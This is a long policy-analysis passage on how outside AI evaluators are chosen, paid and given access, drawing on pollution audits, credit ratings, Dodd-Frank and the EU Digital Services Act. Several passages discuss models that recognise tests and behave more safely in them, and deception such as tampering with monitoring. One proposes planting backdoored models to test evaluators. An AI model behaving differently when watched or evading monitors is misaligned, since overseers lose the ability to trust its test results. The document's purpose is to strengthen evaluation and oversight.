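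Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system than at plants that had hired it directly. This suggests that the reform did not work simply by bringing in better auditors, and that licensing alone may not be enough. Changing the incentives made a large difference in Gujarat, which seems to count against a psychological argument by Max Bazerman and others, cited by Duflo and colleagues, that auditors find it impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

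Nobody knows which part of the reform caused its effect. Random assignment, central payment and back-checks all began together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. The higher fee may also have contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had its own effect. But every auditor in the reformed system got the new pay at once, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment.

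Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses, the plant can look for a lenient auditor. If back-checks are the only change, an auditor that wants another contract still benefits from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment won't help much if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

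Pollution is also much easier to check than AI risk. A second team with the same instruments can measure the same chimney ten days later, whereas two competent teams can disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Many Gujarati auditors also seem to have been making numbers up, which nobody has shown of METR or any other frontier evaluator. So the 80% figure should not be applied to AI. The failure of the old safeguards is more relevant. Gujarat already had certification, the threat of losing it, and compulsory rotation, much as the American licensing bills would provide or could easily add, and false reports were still routine while the plants hired their own auditors.

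### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the organisations that issue the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this difference in timing to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

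Before the switch, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where the issuer probably paid a larger fee or had more to gain from a better rating. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, worth roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

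This bias is modest, and far from the wholesale fabrication found in Gujarat. The study also measures the effect of payment only where paying gave issuers bargaining power, so it can't show what would happen if issuers paid an agency chosen by someone else.

Higher ratings could also come from better information, though it is hard to see why better information would raise ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, points out that a contract between the agency and the issuer should help private information flow to the agency. Similarly, an AI developer may show more to an evaluator it has hired and trusts. More recent work is consistent with the evidence from the 1974 switch. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one, which found a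 wider gap between their ratings where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that the issuer-pays model gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even in the mortgage-backed markets that collapsed in 2008, higher-rated bonds defaulted less often than lower-rated ones. This argument works better for investors comparing bonds than it would for AI, because agencies can rank bonds correctly and still rate them all too highly. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it is over a danger threshold, and an evaluator that correctly ranks models by danger may still be wrong about that.

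An evaluator's owners can bias its results, as can the fees it receives. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated companies in which those two had important investments more favourably than S&P did, and that the gap was wider for larger and longer-held investments. A rule that covers only an evaluator's own equity in a developer would miss a large investor that owns part of both.

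### Whether competition helps

Supporters of licensed verifiers expect competition to improve evaluation. The credit rating market is a rare chance to test this, because Fitch grew quickly in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch grew a lot with those where it grew less. Where competition increased, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less informative about bond prices. S&P's ratings also got worse at predicting defaults. In one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as sound, but only 2.2 times as likely when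 Fitch's share was high.

They suggest that an agency protects its reputation to earn future profits, and has less reason to do so when a competitor will take some of those profits. They also consider whether issuers shopped for better ratings, but Moody's and S&P rated nearly every corporate bond that Fitch did, so issuers were not usually dropping a strict agency for a lenient one. The formula above therefore doesn't describe this market very well, even if issuers had other ways to apply pressure.

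The finding is disputed. Fitch may have grown in industries that would have had higher ratings anyway, for reasons that are hard to measure. Becker and Milbourn had tried to deal with this problem, for instance by predicting Fitch's growth from its market share in 1995. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) took more account of hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

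The disagreement leaves it uncertain whether more competition harms ratings, but it gives little reason to think that competition among agencies chosen by issuers makes ratings more accurate. More AI evaluators would still be useful, because an allocator needs evaluators to assign, but credit rating gives no good reason to expect that having more of them would, by itself, make them stricter.

### The assignment board that Congress nearly created

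After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted to stop some issuers from choosing their own rating agency. HousingWire's *Dodd bill amendment will assign credit rating agencies deals* reports that the amendment, by Senator Al Franken, passed by 64 votes to 35. It would have required the SEC to set up a board to assign agencies to give the first rating of new structured products, such as bonds backed by pools of mortgages, so that banks could no longer shop around for the best rating. The board would have started with random assignment or something close to it, and later taken the agencies' performance into account.

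The rating agencies opposed the idea, and Congress weakened it in the final Dodd-Frank Act. The text, now in the U.S. Code, directs the SEC to study the subject for up to two years and then create an assignment system as it finds "necessary or appropriate in the public interest". The SEC must use the Senate's design unless it decides that an alternative would be better. Manns observes that this gives the SEC almost complete discretion, since a regulator can describe any decision as serving the public interest.

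The SEC's study came out in December 2012, about five months late, and recommended more discussion. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* (2013) followed in May and included one panel on the assignment system. The SEC did not create the board.

Manns's account suggests that politics was only part of the reason. The SEC had a huge number of other rules to write under the same Act, and had struggled at first to fund a 20-person credit ratings office. It also faced a design problem, because random assignment stops issuers from choosing an agency but gives the agency no reason to be accurate. A careless agency gets as much work as a careful one. Manns feared that small agencies would come to treat assignments as an entitlement.

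Rewarding accuracy requires measuring it, and nobody could agree on how. If the board compared each agency with its peers, every agency would be safest copying the others. Waiting to see which bonds default takes years, and Manns cites the legal scholar John Coffee's estimate that building a reliable record might take a decade or more.

This is a serious objection to an AI clearinghouse. A frontier model may be out of date within months, so no evaluator will ever have ten years of outcomes for comparable models. Gujarat avoided the problem because the colleges could repeat the readings. An AI allocator would similarly have to pay another evaluator to repeat some tests soon after the first evaluator finishes, as the compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues describe would. Legislators should also learn from the wording of Dodd-Frank. A statute that asks an agency to consider an assignment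 system may lead only to a study, so the law should set a start date and a default method to make assignments more likely.

### What is known about AI evaluators

AI evaluators have documented ties to developers, but nobody has measured what effect those ties have on their findings. Accenture's ties are commercial, while METR's are mostly personal, and critics have pointed to specific ones. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to join METR.

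METR responds that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. A tie that arises after an investigation is a weaker ground for suspicion than one that exists during it. A good disclosure rule would cover pending as well as current appointments, so that readers didn't have to work this out from news reports. AI companies and safety officials add that people from frontier developers are well placed to judge what models can do.

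The charge that evaluators and developers form one circle contains two complaints. One is that evaluators will be lenient toward friends and former colleagues. The other, which Curi also describes, is that some evaluators are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and in which many people worry about catastrophes from AI. An evaluator with those worries might be too harsh, or might focus on catastrophic risks and neglect more ordinary ones. Donors who share its outlook could reinforce this, so an evaluator that refuses developers' money can still be influenced by its funders.

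METR published criticism of Anthropic but also agreed that the risk had been low, so it seems to have been neither simply lenient nor determined to raise the alarm. A subtler bias is still possible, particularly in the choice of what to test.

The known policies on money, such as Anthropic's rule on equity, OpenAI's on pay and AEF-1's conditions for independence, address the more obvious conflicts of interest but don't remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back. Equity rules also need to cover individual staff, since someone who leaves a developer to work for an evaluator may keep shares in their old employer.

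None of these ties is a confirmed case of evaluator shopping. But outsiders would find it hard to detect one because, as Brundage and colleagues note, public information seldom shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. A lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that shopping doesn't happen.

A developer could test for bias directly by giving the same model, access and deadline to two evaluators, one that it chose and one that someone else assigned, and letting both publish. A single pair would prove little because competent teams differ anyway, but a consistent gap over 20 or 30 models would be hard to explain by those differences alone. Until someone runs such a comparison, the case for bias in AI evaluation rests on incentives and on what happened in other industries.

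### Which remedies close which routes

Each of the usual remedies addresses a different source of bias, so a developer can adopt one in good faith and still leave most of the bias in place.

| Remedy | Selection before the work | Repeat business | Side contracts and equity | Shared circles | Control of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Exposes it, if abandoned evaluations count | Exposes it | Exposes them | Exposes the obvious ties | Exposes redactions |
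| Recusal | No effect | No effect | Removes them | Removes close personal ties | No effect |
| Rotation | No effect if the developer picks the successor | Reduces it | No effect | Reduces them | No effect |
| Pooled payment | No effect | Removes the fee, but not the wish for another invitation | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Random assignment | Removes it | Mostly removes it | No effect | Little effect in a small field | No effect |

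Disclosing financial relationships is easy, and Brundage and colleagues want it to be mandatory. But readers still have to correct for the conflict of interest themselves, and few would know how much to discount a report if, for example, the evaluator's parent company buys software from the developer.

Disclosure is much more effective against evaluator shopping. Suppose developers had to register every outside evaluation before it began, and a reader could see that four evaluators had failed a model before a fifth passed it. With the probabilities used earlier, that record is about 900 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one. The published pass would be mildly reassuring on its own, but the full record would be strong evidence that the model was unsafe. Registration wouldn't catch a developer that went straight to a lenient evaluator, but it would require no new institution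 beyond a public list.

Recusal works for conflicts tied to a particular person or contract. An investigator whose spouse works for a developer can stay off that developer's cases and work on others. Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. It makes sense to apply these only to the former employer. Barring former Anthropic staff from evaluating Google as well would waste some of the few people who can do the work.

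Rotating evaluators has the weakest record. Gujarat limited auditors to three years with each plant, but this did not prevent false reports, presumably because auditors still wanted other plants to hire them. A developer that picks each new evaluator can also keep picking lenient ones.

Anthropic itself says it wants pooled payment. On its own, this remedy would do less than its supporters hope, because evaluators who are strict would no longer lose a fee but could still lose their access, which probably matters more to an organisation like METR. Pooling makes most sense as a way to support assignment by an allocator, who can't easily send evaluators to developers that refuse to pay them.

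Random assignment closes the two routes that developers control most directly. In the shopping formula, it reduces n to one, so an unsafe model falsely passes 20% of the time instead of 67%. The draw should include only evaluators who are qualified for the task and free of conflicts. Random selection also limits favouritism by the allocator, who can't control the outcome of a fair draw but can still decide who enters it.

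The remaining 20% comes from evaluators' own mistakes, which assignment doesn't reduce. To reduce them, an allocator needs to find out who makes them. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports the change. In AI, a laboratory could train a model with a hidden dangerous ability or a backdoor, and the allocator could secretly include it among the real assignments. An evaluator that missed it would lose work or get extra scrutiny. Assignment also doesn't give an evaluator the right to publish, which needs its own clause in a contract or statute.

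Testing evaluators on planted faults would provide the benchmark that the SEC never found, without waiting ten years for disasters. It would also tempt evaluators to specialise in faults that laboratories know how to plant, much as Manns expected rating agencies to shape their methods around whatever score the board used. The allocator would have to keep changing the faults, and would still learn little about how well an evaluator finds dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

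## Dividing access and methods among several evaluators

Random assignment stops a developer from picking lenient evaluators, but those chosen could still all miss the same flaw. An allocator therefore has to consider evaluators as a group as well as individually.

Suppose three evaluators examine the same model and each misses 40% of its flaws. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a particular flaw is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so together they find nearly 94% of the flaws.

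Now suppose that a quarter of the flaws show up only under white-box access, which none of the three evaluators has. At least 25% of the flaws will go unseen, however many evaluators the allocator adds without that access. If each evaluator still misses 40% of all flaws, it misses 20% of those it could find, because 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. Together the three miss 25.6% of all flaws, four times the earlier figure. Adding a fourth evaluator with the same access reduces this only to 25.1%.

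Giving one of the original three white-box access would help far more. Suppose this evaluator still misses 40% of flaws overall, but now misses 40% of each kind. The group then misses only 11.2% of all flaws, because this evaluator's mistakes differ from those of the other two. An allocator that judged evaluators only by their individual records would see no reason to make the change.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows what share of real flaws needs white-box access to find. Evaluators can also share a blind spot when a model has "evaluation awareness", which Apollo Research (2026) warns about. Such a model can tell a test from real use and behave more safely in the test. If it were deceptive, it could fool every team that relies on watching its behaviour. Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit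 from that, but the argument is sound, since another team asking similar questions would probably be fooled too.

One kind of access often can't replace another. Charnock and colleagues point out that even with the full training data, an evaluator could not easily find a backdoor by querying the model. Extra documents don't help much if the evaluator has no time to read them. But some kinds of access can make up for a lack of time. If the developer reveals the probabilities behind the model's answers, an evaluator needs fewer samples to get a precise result.

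Evaluators can also all examine the same system and miss others. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole company by one part of it an "abstraction error." A developer may have research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with more permissions than its public product. Three evaluators could correctly find the public product safe while nobody examines a riskier internal system. A correct finding can also go out of date when the developer gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter. The allocator therefore needs a list of the developer's systems as well as a list of each evaluator's methods.

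Evaluators also need permission to share their findings with each other, since a confidentiality clause could prohibit it. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to let evaluators report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

### What access evaluators have been given

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluation reports and other public information about access. They found large differences between the kinds of access:

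- **Queries:** Evaluators could usually query a model before its release, and some could also read its chain of thought or use a helpful-only version.
- **Fine-tuning and probabilities:** Some developers had offered these in the past, along with control over how the model picks its words.
- **Safeguards:** OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, with details of how they work and where they are weak.
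- **Training data:** No frontier developer appeared to have gone beyond basic information, such as which topics it had excluded.
- **White-box access:** No outside evaluator had tried this on a closed model.

The shared blind spot in the example was close to the real situation at the start of the year. The review covered only public information, so some evaluators may have had deeper access than it shows.

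Evaluators also had little time. No developer appeared to have allowed more than the EU Code's usual 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was concerned that the model's low rate of deception might partly reflect its awareness of being tested. Apollo had little of the time or deeper access needed to check this.

Evaluators also lose some of their time to technical problems. Brundage and colleagues, drawing partly on their own experience, list very low query limits, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and updates that invalidate earlier results. Developers sometimes switch to a weaker version of a model when their servers are overloaded, without telling the evaluator. The evaluator could then report that the model lacks a dangerous ability after testing only the weaker version.

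Evaluators have gained deeper access since January, mainly through the embedded work at Anthropic and OpenAI. For its November programme, OpenAI chose four assessors with different skills, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choices but not of the limits on access. If OpenAI lets Goodfire study its models' internals, that could close part of the gap that Charnock and colleagues found.

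### Matching access to the claim

Giving an evaluator access does not guarantee useful evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and examines how to make the results useful now that companies have promised access. An evaluator might have a desk, a staff badge and a hundred documents and still be unable to say whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The allocator should first identify the claim the public needs checked, then work out what access an evaluator would need to check it.

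Brundage and colleagues offer a scale for this. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusion.

| Level | Typical time and access | What an auditor can detect | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
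| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and interviews across the company | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas it didn't sample, and hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
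| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspections, checks on hardware and several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden projects | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated |

An AAL-1 auditor could report that three weeks of queries turned up no sign that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. Claiming that the developer has no more dangerous model in-house would require at least AAL-3, where the auditor can account for how the company uses its computers.

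The levels measure confidence in an audit's finding, not the safety of the company. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Companies will be tempted to advertise a high level as if it were a good grade, so any public statement should give the level and the finding together.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they thought AAL-2 could be achieved by mid-2026 and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027. In its autumn study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had much of the access that AAL-2 calls for, but the study's subject was too narrow for it to count as an AAL-2 audit of the company's safety.

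They also give very uncertain cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Suppose an allocator has $1.8 million, and an AAL-1 audit costs $400,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million. It could buy four AAL-1 audits, with $200,000 left over, or two AAL-1 audits and one AAL-2 audit. If the AAL-2 audit can reveal the hidden quarter of flaws from the earlier example, the four AAL-1 audits would miss about 25% of all flaws and the mixed group of three about 11%.

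At the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, someone other than the developer must pay the auditor. AAL-4 also requires separate teams that share no dependencies, which is close to the condition that made the 6.4% figure valid. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4 infeasible at present.

Charnock and colleagues propose a simpler scale that covers only access. Level 1 is black-box access and basic information, and suits a minor update. Level 2 adds tools such as fine-tuning, for a model much more capable than the last. Level 3 is white-box access with full internal reports, for when the release decision depends on the result. They believe the three levels match the EU Code's standards of "appropriate" access, though they admit that the Code can be read in other ways. Even Level 1 includes at least 20 business days, so the evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short of it.

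Either scale needs a rule for what happens when a developer refuses access. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference if the developer has no good reason, as financial auditors do. A member of Redwood Research who writes as Buck on the forum LessWrong warns that this can make an assessor less credible. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated developers' safety practices, gave Google a low security score because the company had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then trusted its ratings less. But if an assessor gives only its best guess, a company with something to hide benefits from staying silent. An assessor would avoid most of this problem by giving its best guess and separately stating that the company withheld the evidence needed to check it.

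### What varied access costs

Each additional evaluator is another possible source of leaks. If each had a 2% chance of leaking something important in a year, five evaluators would have a 9.6% chance of at least one leak. Deeper access also makes a leak more harmful. Charnock and colleagues note that someone with a model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and design, and that tests of a safety filter produce a list of ways to bypass it. An evaluator who works for several developers could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

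Dividing the work can reduce this risk if each evaluator gets only what its task requires. The team studying a model's activations doesn't need the company's incident reports, and the team interviewing staff doesn't need access to the model. Developers can also log what evaluators do and close their accounts automatically. Newer tools would let an evaluator and a developer run a test without either seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one such tool, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

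Varied access also makes more work for the developer, which must negotiate each agreement, set up secure systems and find engineers to answer questions. Even with standard contracts, a small developer might struggle to host five teams at once, and the staff who can help evaluators are often the ones who would fix the problems evaluators find.

Results also become harder to compare. OpenAI has found that performance can depend heavily on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. A model may finish a job with a harness that keeps a record of earlier steps and retries failed ones, but never complete it with a simpler harness. If two evaluators disagree about a model, the reason could be the harness, the version they tested, the time they had or their skill at elicitation. Readers often can't tell which, because many reports leave out these details.

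An allocator could ask every evaluator to run a small common set of tests with the same harness before starting its own work. If the common results match, later differences in their findings probably come from methods or access. A second evaluator repeating a test would need the same access as the first, and the developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available, even if it had since been replaced.

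Buck argues that making AI developers easy to compare helps put pressure on them but discourages them from sharing secrets, because each worries about looking worse than its rivals. He says METR deliberately made it very hard to compare the four companies in its pilot report on internal AI agents. An allocator could reasonably use both approaches, with comparable public results for standard tests and a less comparable report on what evaluators learned inside the companies.

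Buck also separates producing facts from analysing them. Breaking into a company's systems takes different skills from judging from all the available evidence whether the risk is acceptable, and he doubts that one organisation needs to do both. This is a good argument for having one evaluator read everyone else's results. Otherwise, several teams could each do careful work without anyone noticing what they had all left out.

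### Which methods suit public and private bodies

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from Oxford's AI governance initiative, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues set out criteria for dividing evaluation work between government and everyone else. They focus on who should design an evaluation, but note that designing and running one often overlap, because eliciting a model's abilities can mean adapting the test to that model while running it.

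One paper describes four arrangements. A government institute can design the evaluation itself, design it with contractors, or fund outside groups to work independently. In the fourth arrangement, the AI company designs it. Having the institute design the evaluation itself offers secrecy and independence, but it is expensive and does little to help other evaluators grow. Outside groups can try more experimental methods, though officials have less control over quality. The company has the most expertise but also the clearest conflict of interest.

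An allocator choosing between these first asks who is capable of the work, which depends on the expertise, classified information, model access and money it requires. The allocator then asks which of the capable bodies is most suitable, considering speed, independence and whether someone else could check the result. A conflict of interest matters less if an outsider could quickly tell if the test didn't work. Speed counts for more when the danger is urgent and no adequate test exists.

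The memo recommends that government institutes themselves test whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, using close to white-box access, because the work could require classified information and deep access. For a study of whether a model helps people do dangerous biology with public information, and for black-box tests of hacking ability, it recommends funding several outside groups and perhaps also requiring companies to design some checkable tests.

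The reasoning is sensible, but the criteria have no weights, so two officials could apply them to the same test and disagree. The answers can also change quickly, as the hacking example shows. The memo treats most of the information needed for such tests as unclassified, but the US government has since made a classified benchmark central to its policy on AI and cyberattacks. Both views may be right if outside groups test for ordinary hacking and staff with security clearances test for attacks on military or critical systems. An allocator would then have to divide a single risk between public and private evaluators.

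Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that public bodies negotiate model access on behalf of outside evaluators, at least for risks that fall mainly on the public. An institute in this role would actually allocate access, and its officials would see what the contracts contain and whether anyone was covering the right risks.

### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The nearest working precedent for an outside allocator of access is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It gives researchers a way to get data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so that they can study systemic risks such as interference in elections. According to the European Commission (2025), qualifying researchers can get data that is already publicly accessible on the service, but for non-public data they must apply to a national regulator, called a Digital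 Services Coordinator, and meet further conditions.

The Coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base decides whether to approve an application. For many large platforms this is Ireland's media regulator. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, which reproduces the text of the article, applicants have to:

- belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests
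- disclose who funds the research
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential
- show that the data they want, and the time they want it for, are necessary and proportionate to the research
- commit to publishing the results free of charge.

Under the test of necessity and proportionality, researchers cannot ask for everything a company has. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator's guidance, adds that the data must be limited in scope. A researcher studying how a platform recommends videos to teenagers might justify requesting a sample of recommendations, but not every user's private messages.

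If the Coordinator approves the application, it sends the company a reasoned request with a deadline. The company has 15 days to ask for a change, but only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give access, or other data that would serve the same purpose, and the Coordinator then has 15 days to decide. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, the Coordinator also determines the form of access.

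This procedure would transfer well to AI. Suppose an evaluator asks for a model's activations to look for signs of deception, and the developer fears that someone could use them to copy the model. The developer would have to suggest an alternative, such as running the evaluator's analysis on its own servers and returning the results. An outside official would then decide whether the alternative was good enough. The developer could protect its secrets without making the final decision, and the official would only need to judge between two concrete proposals. The clearinghouse design similarly settles disputes through arbitration.

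The system is too new to judge with confidence. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data only since 29 October 2025, as Agence Europe reported in *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). Two months later, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) found that significant legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered research. In a conference keynote on Article 40 in September 2026, the researcher Katrin Weller treated it as helpful but imperfect, according to Bruns's summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

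One problem is that the law never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering only predefined datasets that are anonymised and aggregated. If a law promised evaluators access to "the model", a developer could similarly supply the public version and withhold the helpful-only one. Tech Policy Press raises the opposite concern, that Coordinators may lack sufficient means to reject applications that pose a security risk.

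Article 40 will soon apply to an AI developer, OpenAI. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*, from Telecompaper, reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional duties. Researchers may then be able to request data on how ChatGPT affects its users. They seem unlikely to get the model's weights or a version without safeguards, because Article 40 was written for platforms.

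The precedent's two 15-day periods add up to a month, half the average time between a leading lab's releases. That may be acceptable for research on a service already in use, but not for a test before release. Coordinators also judge applications one at a time, so each decision could be correct even if 20 approved projects all studied election interference and none studied harm to children. An AI allocator could copy the vetting and the rule on alternatives, but it would have to add a check on what the approved evaluators cover as a group.

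### Which allocator could spread access deliberately

An allocator that deliberately gives evaluators different access has to know where the gaps are, protect what it learns, and want the gaps filled. None of the four candidates is strong on all three.

| Allocator | Knowledge | Security | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on its own systems, weak on other companies' | Strong, because secrets can stay on its premises | Weak, because a gap can spare it an embarrassing finding |
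| Government institute | Good on classified threats and on several developers' models | Strong, with cleared staff and secure facilities | Strong for national security, less certain for other harms |
| Regulator | Depends on reports unless it hires technical staff | Adequate for documents, unproven for model internals | Wants risks covered, but may prefer uniform tests |
| Clearinghouse | Would see evaluations across the industry, but has to build expertise | Its collection of findings would attract spies | Strongest, if developers can't withdraw their money |

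A developer can assemble a good group of evaluators when it wants to, as OpenAI's four assessors suggest. But it has little reason to look for its worst gap and invite someone to examine it. It also can't see a weakness shared across the industry, such as every company's evaluators relying on the same test.

A government institute could see such a pattern, because it tests models from several companies. The more likely problem is that it would keep the deepest access for itself. Adan and colleagues examined the three published joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. There may have been good practical reasons for this, but an allocator that also evaluates should have to explain why it gave itself the deepest access.

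A regulator can require variety, but officials answer to courts and legislators, and it is easier to defend treating every developer identically than to explain why evaluators fine-tuned one developer's model and not another's. Identical tests are fair and give comparable results, but they also miss the same problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm. An inexpensive remedy would be to make each developer file a coverage plan before release, listing its systems, the main risks, the method and access used to test each system for each risk, and the combinations left untested. The regulator could then question the gaps without designing the tests itself.

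A clearinghouse would have the best overview and the least reason to protect any particular developer. But inviting bids and picking one winner for each evaluation, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, doesn't guarantee variety, because reviewers who favour the strongest individual bid could repeatedly choose similar evaluators. To get variety, the committee would have to score each bid partly on what it adds to the work already under way. That takes technical experts, whom the clearinghouse would need to hire or borrow from an institute.

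### Whether developers act on the findings

Finding more flaws is worthwhile only if someone fixes them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the most direct study of whether developers fix them. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models, of which 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

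The researchers judged that 179 of the findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. The study found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

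Developers may have fixed some of the 86% of serious findings that were counted as having no response, either quietly or without crediting the evaluator. They also have a legitimate reason to keep quiet about some security fixes. But if a company can't or won't show that it responded, outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, so the study is better evidence of poor accountability than of inaction.

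The result still matters for how an allocator spends its money. In the earlier example, giving one of three evaluators white-box access raised the share of flaws found from about 74% to 89%. If developers fixed only 14% of the flaws found, the share both found and fixed would rise from about 10% to 12%. Doubling the rate of fixes instead would raise it to about 21%. The true rate is probably higher than 14%, so this example exaggerates the contrast, but whenever the rate is low, it is worth spending on getting flaws fixed as well as on finding them.

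The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. An allocator could start by setting a deadline for the developer to answer each serious finding in writing. A reserve like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose could then pay for checking the fixes.
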